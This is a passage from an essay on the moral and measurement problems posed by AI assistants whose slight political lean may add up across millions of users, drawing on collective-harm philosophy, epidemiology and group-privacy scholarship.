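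Public debate could deteriorate in this way too. Each time people rely slightly more on the same assistant, their arguments may become a little clearer but also a little more alike, and we may be unable to tell whether the debate has improved. After a thousand such steps, it could still be much worse than at the start.

Hedden shows that one more step can be wrong even here, if we don't know how many steps others will take. If every number is equally likely, taking the step replaces a chance of the best outcome with an equal chance of the worst and leaves the chances of all the intermediate outcomes unchanged, as in Elga's lottery. The decision rule Hedden uses permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on some ranking of the hard-to-compare outcomes, and taking the step doesn't have it on any ranking. The same rule would permit the step if we knew exactly what everyone else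 would do.

These replies give evaluators a reason to take tiny contributions seriously even when they can't find a threshold. But they don't provide a figure like the 8%, which requires measuring how the harm grows with the number of contributions.

### Treating added risk as a harm

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but considers his imaginary torturers a poor guide to real cases. Pain is only one kind of harm, and a chemical can damage people who feel nothing. Judging acts as a set is also difficult in practice, because we often don't know whether the other acts have occurred. A company can therefore escape blame for its own small contribution by claiming that they haven't.

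Shrader-Frechette would replace Parfit's approach with probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers and epidemiologists use. It counts an increase in the probability of damage as a harmful effect of a single act, and estimates the increase from a *dose-response curve*, which relates exposure to the frequency of an outcome. She cites an estimate that each rad of radiation, a unit of dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers. If risk is proportional to dose, giving 20 million people a hundredth of a rad each would cause about 40 cancers. Nobody would feel the dose, and no doctor could tell which 40 cancers it had caused. A torturer who turns the switch one step can likewise do harm by bringing the victim closer to the point where the next jolt will hurt.

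For persuasion, the dose might be the number of slanted answers someone reads, and the response might be the probability that they switch parties. The difficulty is in estimating the effect of small doses. Suppose a ten-minute conversation in which a model argues for a party raises support for that party by 5 percentage points, and an ordinary answer with a slight lean is a fiftieth of that dose. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the ordinary answer raises support by 0.1 points, or 20,000 votes among 20 million users. If influence below some minimum has no effect, the answer changes no votes. An experiment large enough to measure the conversation's effect would usually be much too small to tell which is true.

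It is also debatable whether an increased risk harms someone who never suffers the damage. An evaluator can leave that question open, because before anyone has voted, the expected number of switched votes is 40,000 whether we describe the assistant as affecting 20 million people slightly or 40,000 people completely.

### A slight shift in a whole population

Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes that greatly affect a population but hardly affect most of its members. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. For example, a mother over 40 is far more likely than a mother under 30 to have a child with Down's syndrome, but there were so many younger mothers that they had about half of all such children.

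Rose concluded that a measure can greatly benefit a community while offering little to each person who takes part. He called this the *prevention paradox*. Lowering everyone's blood pressure slightly can prevent more heart attacks than treating only people whose blood pressure is very high. But most of the people who give up salt to lower their blood pressure would never have had a heart attack.

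The same arithmetic can apply to opinions. Suppose 20 million users each have a score from 0 to 100 for distrust in elections. The scores form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. People who score above 70 tend to reject the result when their side loses. A score of 70 is two standard deviations above the average, so 2.28% of users, or about 455,000 people, score higher than that.

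Now suppose an assistant raises everyone's score by one point. The line is then 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and 2.87% of users, or about 574,000 people, are beyond it. That is 119,000 more people who tend to reject election results, an increase of 26%.

A different assistant might leave almost everyone alone but persuade one user in a thousand that all elections are rigged. It would push at most 20,000 people over the line, about a sixth as many. But a tester who read transcripts would be much more likely to notice it, because some of the conversations would look alarming.

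This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the assistant moves people near the cutoff of 70 as much as people in the middle. If users with scores in the high sixties ignored what it told them about politics, the average could rise by nearly a full point while the extreme group barely grew. The second is that someone whose score rises from 69.5 to 70.5 begins to behave like others above 70. Doctors can check a similar assumption about blood pressure by following patients for years and testing treatments. Checking it for a scale of distrust would require showing that people act differently after an assistant has shifted their score.

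### Whether small effects need proof each time

Psychologists disagree about how far researchers can take such assumptions for granted. *Small Effects* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2022) argues from genetics that we should expect small effects. Complex traits usually depend on many genes, each with a tiny influence, and complex behaviour probably has many causes too. The paper concludes that journals that demand large effects encourage researchers to exaggerate and to overlook the influences most likely to be real. It adds that small effects can have substantial consequences at scale and over time.

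In *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) reply that psychologists who once dismissed small effects automatically now risk making the opposite mistake, accepting any effect as potentially important because it could add up. But an effect measured in a study can shrink rather than grow outside it, for example if people get used to a message or hear an opposing one. They want researchers to consider the processes that would weaken an effect as well as those that would strengthen it, and to give reasons for its importance that others can check.

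Demanding proof is easiest to justify for effects that supposedly build up over time. Suppose an assistant moves its users by 0.2 points a month. If every shift lasts, they will have moved by 2.4 points after a year. If half of the accumulated effect fades before each new month's shift, their total shift will never exceed 0.4 points. An evaluator couldn't tell from a one-month experiment which outcome to expect.

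Adding up effects across people needs less extra theory, because the total is the average effect multiplied by the number of people. But multiplying also magnifies any error in the average. If a study estimates the effect at 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.3 points either way, the total across 20 million voters could be anything from 100,000 votes gained to 20,000 lost. An evaluator who reported only the middle figure of 40,000 votes gained would hide the fact that the study had not established whether the effect gains or loses votes.

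Götz and colleagues are still right that a small effect on individuals is no reason to dismiss the total effect. Anvari and colleagues ask people who call an effect unimportant to justify that claim, just as people who call it important must. A developer who considers 0.2 points harmless should be able to explain why, for instance by showing that the effect fades within days or that few people use the assistant where elections are close.

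## Harm done jointly by many actors

In the example so far, a single developer has caused the whole shift of 40,000 votes. Suppose instead that 20 developers each have a million of the 20 million users, and that all their assistants lean slightly toward the same party. Each developer moves 2,000 voters, which changes the margin by 4,000 votes. The party wins by 50,000 votes, but would have lost by 30,000 if all the assistants had been balanced.

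Each of the 20 developers can truthfully say that the party would still have won, by 46,000 votes, if its own assistant had been balanced, and would still have lost if only its own assistant had leaned. Yet together the developers changed the winner. Sartorio (2023) discusses cases like this, in which people who don't coordinate make a difference together but not individually. They seem clearly responsible for the result, but it is hard to base their responsibility on what each of them caused.

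If the election is as hard to predict as in the earlier example, then by Kagan's reasoning each developer has a twentieth of the original assistant's 8% chance of changing the winner. Each developer's expected harm is also a twentieth of the original figure, or 40 million dollars, which is a strong reason to correct the lean. But this reasoning helps little when the result is almost certain, or when the harm has no threshold, as Nefsky thinks is possible. It also doesn't explain why the developers should answer for the result if the vote count later makes clear that no single developer made a difference. Several philosophers have tried to fill these gaps by treating the harm as something people do together.

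### Who belongs to the group

Parfit blamed each torturer for belonging to a group whose members together cause great suffering, but it isn't always clear who is in such a group. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act makes no difference to a harm should count as part of the group that causes it.

Parfit's answer was to include only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Kahn's *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023) tests this rule on an imaginary lake. Twenty people release one chemical into it, thirty release another and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. Under Parfit's rule, only the twenty would be to blame, although the other seventy did much the same thing. In the election, at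 least 13 of the 20 developers would have had to correct their assistants to change the result. Any 13 would do, so a particular developer can't use the rule to determine whether it is in the group.

Fairness might seem a better basis for responsibility. In another of Parfit's examples, ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will give every man an equal share. One pint adds only a drop to each share, too little to notice. The philosopher Garrett Cullity argues that the group has a duty to relieve the men, and that it is unfair to keep your pint while others give theirs.

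Nefsky replies with a story about a group pushing a car uphill. One member, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't make the car go faster or anyone else's work easier, so it doesn't seem to be a share of the work. Likewise, if a pint does nothing for the thirsty men, giving it isn't a share of the work. Fairness could still mean that nobody should end up with more water than the others, but you could achieve that by pouring your pint onto the ground. Nefsky concludes that we first have to show that a single contribution isn't useless.

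### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, tries to show that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. People usually assume that it can't, but Nefsky suggests that many voters implicitly think it can. They see their vote as a small step toward getting their candidate elected, without imagining that the result will depend on it.

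*The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) sets out Nefsky's test, on which an act could help to bring about an outcome if, at the time, it is possible both that the outcome will occur partly because enough people act in that way and that it will fail to occur partly because too few do. Adding a pint to the water cart passes the test if it is still uncertain whether the thirsty men will get relief. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) contrasts this with a case in which a perfectly reliable machine will fill the rest of the cart, however much people give. The men may still drink your water, but your gift is superfluous because a shortage of gifts can't leave them thirsty.

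The same test applies to contributions to harm. The reason to hold back is stronger when the harm is more serious, when the contribution is larger and, Nefsky suggests, when the outcome is less settled. She considers the resulting duty *imperfect*, meaning that people must hold back often enough, but not every time. This suits drivers, who make thousands of small choices about when to use their cars, better than it suits developers, because one decision about a model can govern millions of conversations.

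Asker's main objection is that the reason to help can be very weak. Nefsky criticises appeals to expected harm because a tiny chance of making a difference may give someone a reason so weak that a minor inconvenience could outweigh it. But a small chance of making a small contribution has the same problem, especially when other factors mostly decide the outcome. If the economy and the candidates affect an election far more than AI assistants do, one small developer may have only a weak reason to correct its assistant's lean.

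*What Is the Point of Helping?* raises a different problem by supposing that the other 9,999 pints would come from machines, each as likely to release a pint as a person would be to give one. If your pint can be useful only because of a lack of other people's *acts*, you have no reason to add it, even if everyone else on earth will die without enough water. If machines count too, you have a reason to add your pint even when a single machine will release either all of the other 9,999 pints or none, though adding it then seems pointless.

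This matters for AI because rival assistants may be slanted by accident. It would be odd if one developer's responsibility depended on whether its rivals chose their assistants' slant or it came from training data. Nefsky could reply that releasing a model is an act in either case, but the example suggests that the source of the other contributions matters less than how likely they are.

### Complicity in what a group does

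In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a harm they do together if each of them intends to do their part in a shared project, regardless of how much difference each one makes. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes how he applies this to the firebombing of Dresden. Someone who took part can't dismiss the deaths by saying that just as many people would have died without him. He owes some response, such as regret or self-scrutiny, that a person at home in Iowa does not.

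Someone can be accountable in this sense without having done wrong. If you ruin a flower bed by spreading our picnic blanket on it while I fetch the drinks, I may owe the gardener an apology even though I did nothing wrong.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains how Kutz also applies the idea to employees. In one example, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because he keeps working with the company, though he may dislike its aims. An engineer at an AI company who knows that a client is using her work to slant political answers would be in a similar position, even if she never writes a slanted answer herself.

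Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz argues that such employees can't plausibly keep seeing their work as separate from its purpose, but some people do this easily. She would ask instead whether an employee's description of the job is coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. If a company's business is covert political influence, an engineer can't coherently describe her work there as neutral, even if she sincerely believes it is.

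Nefsky has a more basic objection to Kutz's account. A torturer who turns the dial only because he will get 50 dollars, and who is sure that his turn hurts nobody, doesn't seem to intend to do his part in torturing anyone. Kutz sometimes counts expressing support for a project as taking part in it, but then someone could join the effort to relieve the thirsty men by wearing a supportive T-shirt while keeping the water.

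Kutz recognises that many harms involve no shared project. Drivers aren't working together to damage the climate, and rival AI developers may only be competing for customers. Lawson (2013) would therefore extend blame to people who *knowingly* take part in a collective harm. That would include a developer that has measured its assistant's lean, knows that its rivals' assistants lean the same way, and doesn't correct it. But a developer that never measured the lean could plead ignorance, so Lawson's standard also needs a duty to find out.

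### Duties that nobody could reasonably reject

Kahn designed her theory for harms that people cause without a shared project. She calls a harm *essentially aggregative* when it results from acts that nobody coordinated and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms we can attribute to each act alone. Like Scanlon, she takes a *contractualist* approach and looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, but she doesn't assume that people's complaints can never be added together. She also judges each principle by what would happen if most but not all people followed it.

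One principle would forbid any kind of act that sometimes contributes to such a harm. This would prevent the harm, but it would restrict people unreasonably. For example, no affluent person could ever move to a working-class neighbourhood, because too many such moves can push out existing residents. Parfit's smallest group would restrict people much less, but Kahn rejects it because one person's refusal to comply can be enough to bring about the harm, and because it burdens some contributors and not others without good reason.

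She prefers a duty of restraint based on Nefsky's test. When a serious harm is likely but not yet certain, everyone whose conduct would contribute to it should hold back unless they have strong reasons not to. The election shows why this is more reliable. If only 13 developers had to correct their assistants and one refused, the favoured party would still win by 2,000 votes. If all 20 had to correct them, 7 could refuse and the party would still lose.

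Kahn considers restraint a temporary measure. In the long run, she thinks people have a duty of *collectivization*, which means working together to create or reform institutions that prevent the harm. A government can divide the burden, enforce the rules and choose one rule where several would work. AI developers could benefit from that kind of coordination, because there is more than one way to treat political parties evenly. One company might give every party equal space, another might give more space to larger parties, and a third might refuse to discuss candidates at all.

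The main difficulty is deciding who has to do this work. Kahn leaves open whether it should fall on the contributors, on those who benefit, on those best able to help or on everyone. She also acknowledges that governments have abused their power, and she would want safeguards. The danger of abuse is greater with political persuasion than with a problem like overfishing, because a government that decides what counts as political balance has an interest in what assistants say about that government.

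### Developers, businesses and users as contributors

The original developer serves all 20 million users, so it is like one person turning every dial and can't excuse itself by saying that no single answer makes a difference. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, makes a similar point about driving. A short Sunday drive may do no noticeable harm, but we can judge a driver's emissions over a whole year as one pattern of conduct. The problem is much harder when a different person performs each act.

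Businesses that build a developer's model into their own products, often called *deployers*, are more like the many torturers. Suppose 5,000 shops, banks and news sites use the same slanted model and have 4,000 users each. Each business moves eight votes, and together they move the same 40,000. No business could detect an eight-vote effect among its own customers. On Lawson's view, the businesses would not be to blame unless someone had told them about the slant. The developer can examine the model itself, so it has a much better chance of finding the slant and can correct it for all 5,000 businesses at once.

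If a business adds the slant, as when a news site instructs a balanced model to favour one party, the business is responsible for all the resulting answers, just as the developer was in the original case. If a party commissions the slant and the developer knowingly supplies it, their relationship depends on what they planned. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* distinguishes people who share a plan from those whose acts may only contribute to someone else's wrongdoing. A developer that helped design the campaign would be one of the planners, while one that sold the party an ordinary model and ignored signs of misuse would be a contributor.

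A developer might say that a rival would have made the sale anyway. Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that in criminal law a person can be an accomplice to a particular crime without having causally contributed to it, as long as their help could have contributed. If the same holds for moral complicity, the availability of another supplier is no defence.

Users are a third kind of contributor. Someone who shares a slanted answer in a family group chat may influence a few more people, but is also a target of the influence. Most users can't tell that an answer is slanted, and they share it to inform their relatives rather than to help a party, so neither Kutz nor Lawson would hold them accountable for the election. A volunteer who deliberately spreads slanted answers for a campaign is different because she shares its aim.

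Users could reasonably reject a strict version of Kahn's duty of restraint, which might seem to require people to stop sharing AI answers about politics before every close election. This would restrict ordinary political conversation when developers can correct the answers' political lean at its source. An imperfect duty of the kind Nefsky describes is easier to accept. It would require users to check surprising claims often enough, especially before sending them to many people.

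### A developer with 5% of the market

Suppose 20 developers each have 5% of the market, and each one's lean matters only because its rivals share it. On Nefsky's account, each developer would have a reason to correct its lean while the result is open, even if it expects its rivals to keep theirs, because a close race could still go against the lean partly for want of enough slanted answers. The reason is weaker than for a developer with half the market, but the stakes are high and the correction may take little effort.

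Nefsky's account gives developers no reason to stop if each is certain that enough others will keep their lean to decide the result. The harm then counts as settled, even though the developers could prevent it together. Nefsky treats the question of why anyone should avoid contributing to an inevitable harm as a separate problem. She illustrates it with Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who could refuse a job in weapons research but knows that someone else would take it. Many people think George has a strong reason to refuse, but the reason can't be that refusing would help prevent the harm.

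Under Kutz's principle, if the developers had agreed to favour the party, each would be accountable for the changed result and not just for the 2,000 votes it switched itself. The principle does not apply if they are only competitors with similar training data. Lawson's broader version would still apply to a developer that knew about the shared lean, so a developer that has found a lean in its own model has a reason to find out whether its rivals' models share it.

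Kahn would require the most of the developer. It should correct its own assistant now, without waiting for its rivals, and work toward a common standard. For example, it could publish its test questions and results, invite others to use them, and support an independent body that tests every major assistant. Correcting an assistant is a smaller sacrifice than giving up driving, because the developer can keep selling its product afterward.

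A developer that tests only its own model may find a lean of 0.2 points without learning whether other assistants cancel it or add to it. Evaluators therefore need to ask rival models the same questions, record the direction and size of each lean, and weight the results by each model's number of users.

A developer that cared only about the vote margin could slant its assistant toward the other party. That would cut the favoured party's lead by 8,000 votes, twice as much as making the assistant balanced would. Kahn's duty of restraint does not require such a slant, and someone who judges each conversation by itself would object that a million users were still getting slanted answers.

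## Groups as the injured party

All 40,000 switched votes could come from one kind of user. Suppose a million of the assistant's 20 million users rent their homes. Support for the favoured party rises by 4 percentage points among them and doesn't change among anyone else, so the average rise across all users is still 0.2 points. The party wins narrowly and repeals a limit on rent increases that most renters wanted to keep. Someone who judges single conversations would ask how the assistant treated each renter, and someone who adds up effects would add up the harm the repeal does to each of them. Others would say the renters have also lost, as a group, some of their power to defend their common interests in an election.

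This idea comes mostly from research on privacy, where scholars had concluded that rights held by individuals no longer protected people well enough.

### Why one person's refusal no longer protects them

Privacy law usually gives people some control over data about themselves, for example by requiring firms to ask for consent. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), a collection of essays by lawyers, philosophers and others, argues that this protection is too narrow. A firm that analyses millions of customers looks for patterns among types of people, such as dog owners or pensioners, and acts on the whole type. It seldom cares who any individual customer is. Customers can't object if they don't know which types the firm has assigned them to.

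Data can still put a group at risk after names are removed. From 2010 to 2012, the Satellite Sentinel Project combined satellite images with reports from the ground to warn of attacks on civilians in Sudan and South Sudan. Nathaniel Raymond, its former director of operations, writes in *Group Privacy* that the project learned where groups of civilians were and how they moved, mostly without data that would identify anyone. In the wrong hands, such information could endanger a whole community. In *Safety in Numbers?*, a chapter of the same book, Taylor (2016) therefore asks whether protecting individuals from identification also protects groups, and argues that groups need privacy too.

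*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) explains how some people's openness can expose others. Even if only a small share of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, that is several million people. A program can learn from them which "likes" tend to go with which orientation, then estimate the orientation of users who left the question blank. A user who answers the question is therefore also deciding for others. Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that likes could also predict ethnicity, religious and political views, and use of addictive substances. Such programs can learn from anonymized data, which the EU's main data protection law does not cover.

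Older threats to privacy involved identifying people in a dataset. In the late 1990s, Massachusetts released hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependents, with the names removed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney linked them to other information and found the governor's record. A prediction, by contrast, can reveal something about a person who isn't in the original data.

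Mühlhoff defines a violation of *predictive privacy* as predicting personal information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be right. Smokers get cancer more often as a group, but a firm that treats Alice as a future cancer patient because she smokes is guessing about her. Mühlhoff also defines predictive privacy as the protection of a whole community against the predictive power of large data processors. Under this second definition, the danger begins when a company acquires a model it could use on anyone, even before the company uses it.

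### From a prediction to a targeted message

The assistant's developer could find renters in the same way. Suppose 400,000 users mention whether they rent or own. The developer removes their names and trains a model to recognise renters from their other questions, such as those about deposits, damp or moving vans. It then applies the model to all 20 million users, including those who have never mentioned their housing.

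If a model that predicts which users rent flags 80% of the million renters and 5% of the 19 million other users, it will flag 800,000 renters and 950,000 people who don't rent. More than half of the people it flags will not be renters.

The developer next tries several political arguments on random samples of the flagged users and keeps the one that works best. Suppose this argument wins over 5% of the renters who see it and none of the others. Showing it to everyone flagged then produces 40,000 new votes, the 4-point rise among all renters. Flagging homeowners by mistake barely hurts the developer, because an argument about rent is merely irrelevant to them. How much such tailoring adds to a good general argument is an empirical question.

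The developer never needs to know a user's name or predict how any individual will vote. In *Group Privacy*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares people in this position to sardines. The fishermen are after the shoal, though a sardine may believe the net is meant for it, so we have to protect the shoal to save the sardine.

### How a group could have a right

One difficulty is that the flagged users were not a group until the model flagged them. Floridi replies that this is true of groups in general. People first choose a purpose, then the features that matter for it, and only then can they say who belongs. For example, a retailer that wants to advertise baby products in Oxford creates the group of pregnant women in Oxford as its target. Because profiling itself picks out the group that may complain about it, we don't need a list of all the groups that have rights before we can say that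 someone has wronged one.

Floridi uses a pile of books to explain what a group right might be. Sceptics about group rights think that rights belong only to individuals, just as each book has an author but the pile doesn't. Moderate supporters think a group has a right because its members do, just as the pile is flammable because each book is. Strong supporters think some rights belong only to the group as a whole, just as the pile can be too heavy to lift although every book is light.

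A California law that lets minors delete what they have posted online fits the moderate view, since the right belongs to each minor. A private funeral fits the strong view better, since it is more natural to say that the mourners share a right to it than that each has a separate one. Floridi accepts both kinds of right, but thinks that even the moderate kind gives lawmakers a reason to protect groups.

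Some defenders of group privacy focus on groups that algorithms assemble. If a few renters in such a group default on their loans, a lender may raise its estimate of the risk for everyone in the group, including renters it has never dealt with. No renter owns this shared profile, so a right to control one's own data doesn't cover it. These writers would give the group a limited right over how others create and use the profile. Lawmakers would weigh that right against individual privacy and the benefits of data analysis.

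### Objections to group rights

There are too many possible groups to protect them all. Just 30 people can form more than a billion. O'Hara and Robertson, also writing in *Group Privacy*, would therefore protect only groups that people know they belong to. Their rule would cover renters, but not the 1.75 million users whom the model flagged as renters.

The flagged users also have no shared will. They have never met, they can't make decisions together, and 950,000 of them were flagged by mistake. If the developer changes the model's cutoff, thousands will join or leave the group without noticing. Floridi points out that strangers can legally become a group, as when buyers of a brand of clothes dryer that could catch fire became eligible for the same settlement. But each of those buyers had a complaint about their own dryer, so the example supports the moderate view at most.

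In *Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information*, Asgarinia (2024) tests groups formed by algorithms against two theories of group rights. In Joseph Raz's theory, members of a group can hold a right together only if it is a right to a *collective good*, a benefit from which it is logically impossible to exclude any member. Raz's example is living in a cultured society. Clean air doesn't qualify, because someone might one day invent a way to control who gets it. In Denise Réaume's theory, a group can hold a right as a single body only if it is a right to a *participatory good*, one that people can produce and enjoy only together, such as a shared culture.

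Asgarinia argues that the privacy of these groups is neither. A firm might encrypt a model so that nobody can read its findings about a group, but an attacker could still use the model to learn something about one member, who would then miss out on the protection. A person can also benefit from not being profiled whether or not anyone else does. A reviewer of the paper objected that the attack shows only a loss of individual privacy. Asgarinia replies that the attacker applies the group's characteristics to the member, but it is still unclear why this wrongs the group and not only that member.

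Asgarinia's argument about interests is stronger. On Raz's theory, people can have interests as members of a group only if they know they are members. On a rival theory by Dwight Newman, a group can have interests of its own, but only if it remains the same group while people join and leave, as a church or a trade union does. The flagged users meet neither condition, because they don't know about the group and changing its members makes it a different group.

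A simpler objection is that the harm to renters consists of harms to individual renters. Each pays more after the repeal, and we can add up the payments without mentioning a group. This is mostly right about the money but less convincing about lost political power, since an individual renter had almost no power over the election. A sceptic can reply that renters' collective power was valuable only because of what it could do for individual renters.

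Group rights can also harm members. Floridi acknowledges that people have used the privacy of the home to hide domestic abuse. A group's right against persuasion could be even more dangerous. The leaders of a strict religious community might claim that an assistant had injured the community by truthfully telling its members how to leave.

### Protecting people without a group right

Asgarinia still thinks that firms and researchers have duties toward the groups they create. In one example, a researcher finds from anonymous data that 88% of people with a particular shopping pattern are probably gay. A hostile government could use this to deny jobs or education to everyone who shops that way, though in a more tolerant country the same finding might put nobody at risk. Asgarinia argues that the researcher must keep the finding from such a government, for example by encrypting the model. This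 argument draws on Robert Goodin's principle that we have special duties to those who are particularly vulnerable to our choices.

A duty of this kind doesn't require the group to know it exists or have a will of its own. It suits cases where an assistant could identify users who are recently bereaved or in debt and exploit their situation. It is harder to apply to 20 million ordinary voters, because none of them is especially vulnerable to a slight lean in an assistant's answers. Saying that the electorate is vulnerable to the developer's choices, even though no single voter is, would again make the group the injured party.

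Mühlhoff also does not need to decide whether a group can hold rights. The first definition of predictive privacy applies even if a company mistreats only one person, and the second protects the community from the company's power. Predictive privacy is therefore easier to defend than a group right, but it is also a less distinctive position, because someone who judges conversations one at a time could accept the first definition.

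### What carries over from privacy to persuasion

The argument about consent also applies to AI persuasion. If some users agree to let a developer learn from their political conversations, the developer can use what it learns to persuade people who refused. Letting each user opt out would not prevent this.

But learning something about people is different from changing their minds. A firm can work out who rents without ever contacting them, and an assistant can give all 20 million users the same slanted answer without predicting anything about them. Predictive privacy doesn't cover the slanted answer, although that answer could move as many votes as the targeted argument.

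Mühlhoff's first definition is also too broad for this purpose. Suppose an assistant guesses from a question that the user is new to economics and gives a simpler explanation. It has predicted something personal and treated the user differently, perhaps without the user knowing. Read literally, the definition classes this as wrong, along with the targeted political argument. An evaluator would need a further test, such as whether the user would object if they knew what the assistant had done.

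Floridi's account is more relevant to persuasion when he describes privacy as protection against unwanted changes to a person's or group's identity. On this view, forcing information on people can breach their privacy, and he gives brainwashing and junk mail as examples. But a rule that covers junk mail would probably also cover most political campaigning. Such a rule also fits an AI assistant poorly, because users usually ask for the information they get.

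The electorate is a better candidate for a group right than the flagged users. Citizens know that they belong to it, and it remains the same electorate when older voters die and younger ones come of age. Raz himself treats a community's self-determination as a right that its members hold together. A fair election also seems to be a collective good, since an election can't be fair for some citizens and rigged for others. The objections to group rights are therefore weakest in the case that matters most here, where millions of voters get the same slanted answers.

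### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm that AI systems can cause. Each requires wrongful damage to someone's interests, so an honest explanation that changes many votes would not count as harm.

| Kind of harm | Whose interests suffer | With the voters' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person's | A renter changes her vote because of a misleading answer |
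| Collective | Those of several people, added together | The same thing happens to 40,000 renters |
| Societal | Those of society as a whole, beyond the sum of individual interests | The election is less fair, including for citizens who have never used the assistant |

Smuha gives three reasons why individuals rarely challenge such systems, even when they have a right to. They may not know what happened to them, or be unable to prove it. Their own loss may be too small to justify a complaint. Or they may have agreed to the practice because they benefit from it, without considering its effect on others. All three apply to the voters' assistant. Smuha therefore compares societal harm to pollution, where enforcement doesn't always depend on an injured individual suing. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, concludes that EU rules still leave out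 the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

But these three kinds leave out the harm that strong supporters of group rights have in mind. Smuha's collective harm is only a sum of harms to individuals, and societal harm affects everyone. If an assistant weakened a language minority in a way that was more than the sum of its members' losses, the harm would be neither collective nor societal in Smuha's sense.

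### When every member gains and the group loses

The case for looking at groups is clearest when no individual seems to have grounds for complaint. A town council might ask 100 residents to estimate the cost of a bridge. Each estimate is typically off by $20 million, but some are too high and others too low, and the errors are independent. Most of the error therefore cancels out, and the average estimate is typically off by only $2 million ($20 million divided by the square root of 100).

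The residents then start using the same assistant, and each becomes a better judge of costs, with the typical error of an estimate falling to 10 million dollars. But part of that error now comes from the assistant and is the same for everyone. Suppose the shared part is typically 8 million dollars and each resident's own part is 6 million (the two combine to 10 million because 8² + 6² = 10²). Averaging the estimates still cancels most of the residents' own errors, but it leaves the shared error in place. The average is now typically wrong by about 8 million dollars, four times as much as before.

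If the council relies on a bad estimate, individual taxpayers will pay for it, which may mean that all harm ultimately falls on individuals. But a test that scored people one at a time would record only an improvement, as with the metaphors written with AI ideas, so even someone who rejects group rights has a reason to test groups.

Political opinions are harder to judge because there is often no correct answer to compare them with. If the residents all adopt the same moderate view on building the bridge, the council may stop hearing arguments that only a minority used to make. But agreement can be good for a group. A tenants' union negotiates better when its members want the same thing, and opinions about a vaccine should converge as people learn that it is safe. So an evaluator who finds that opinions have converged still has to find out why.

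### What an evaluator would measure

Evaluators who accept this view would report effects separately for familiar groups, such as age groups, regions and religions, and for groups that the assistant treats differently. To find the second kind, they could run pairs of test conversations that are identical except for one clue about the user, such as an earlier question about a rental deposit, and check whether the assistant's political answers change.

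Looking at the right group can make an effect much easier to detect. Renters are 5% of the assistant's users, so an experiment with 20,000 typical users would include about 1,000 of them. The margin of error for renters would be about four and a half times as wide as for the whole sample, but the effect on them is 20 times as large. However, if evaluators test 100 groups and accept any result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, they should expect about five false alarms even if the assistant has no effect on anyone. They therefore need to choose the groups in advance or repeat the experiment with new participants.

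Evaluators would also measure how widely opinions vary, such as by standard deviation, both within each group and overall. According to *A Theory of Group Privacy*, sorting people to target them creates echo chambers. The invented figures below show how these echo chambers could go unnoticed. Two groups of equal size give their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a year of using an assistant.

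| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average, both groups together | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation, both groups together | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Average, first group | 40 | 30 |
| Average, second group | 60 | 70 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 20 | 10 |

Disagreement within each group has halved, and the gap between the groups has doubled. But the overall figures are unchanged, because the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for everyone together is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them. That total was 400 + 100 = 500 at the start and 100 + 400 = 500 at the end.

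These comparisons need a randomly chosen control group too, because people may answer more carefully the second time, which can make their opinions look more alike. A change in spread is also harder to interpret than a change in votes. Smuha acknowledges that damage to something as abstract as the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but suggests breaking it into more concrete parts. For public debate, one such part might be the variety of reasons people give for their opinions. If a group's opinions have converged because everyone is repeating the argument the assistant gives most often, other arguments will have become rarer, whereas people who have learned the same fact may still disagree about what to do about it.

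## Doubts that mass persuasion works

Many political scientists would question the 40,000 votes assumed in the arguments so far. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, note that candidates, parties and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American election cycle. Yet researchers who test advertisements, mailings and doorstep visits have struggled to find many votes that these changed. An assistant with a slight lean may change no votes if professionals who set out to persuade people change so few.

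### Why a message may change nothing

A message can't persuade anyone who doesn't notice it, and Simon and Altay consider attention the main bottleneck. Political messages compete with entertainment and with one another for people's limited time, and voters already get more messages during an election than they can take in. Cheap AI-written messages would add to the many that people already ignore. Simon and Altay also think that critics worry too much about the supply of content. For example, people who distrust vaccines are much more likely than others to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, and plenty of such material was available before chatbots existed.

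Nyhan, Pan and colleagues reach a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026). They expect most people to keep following little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and they expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce on a large scale.

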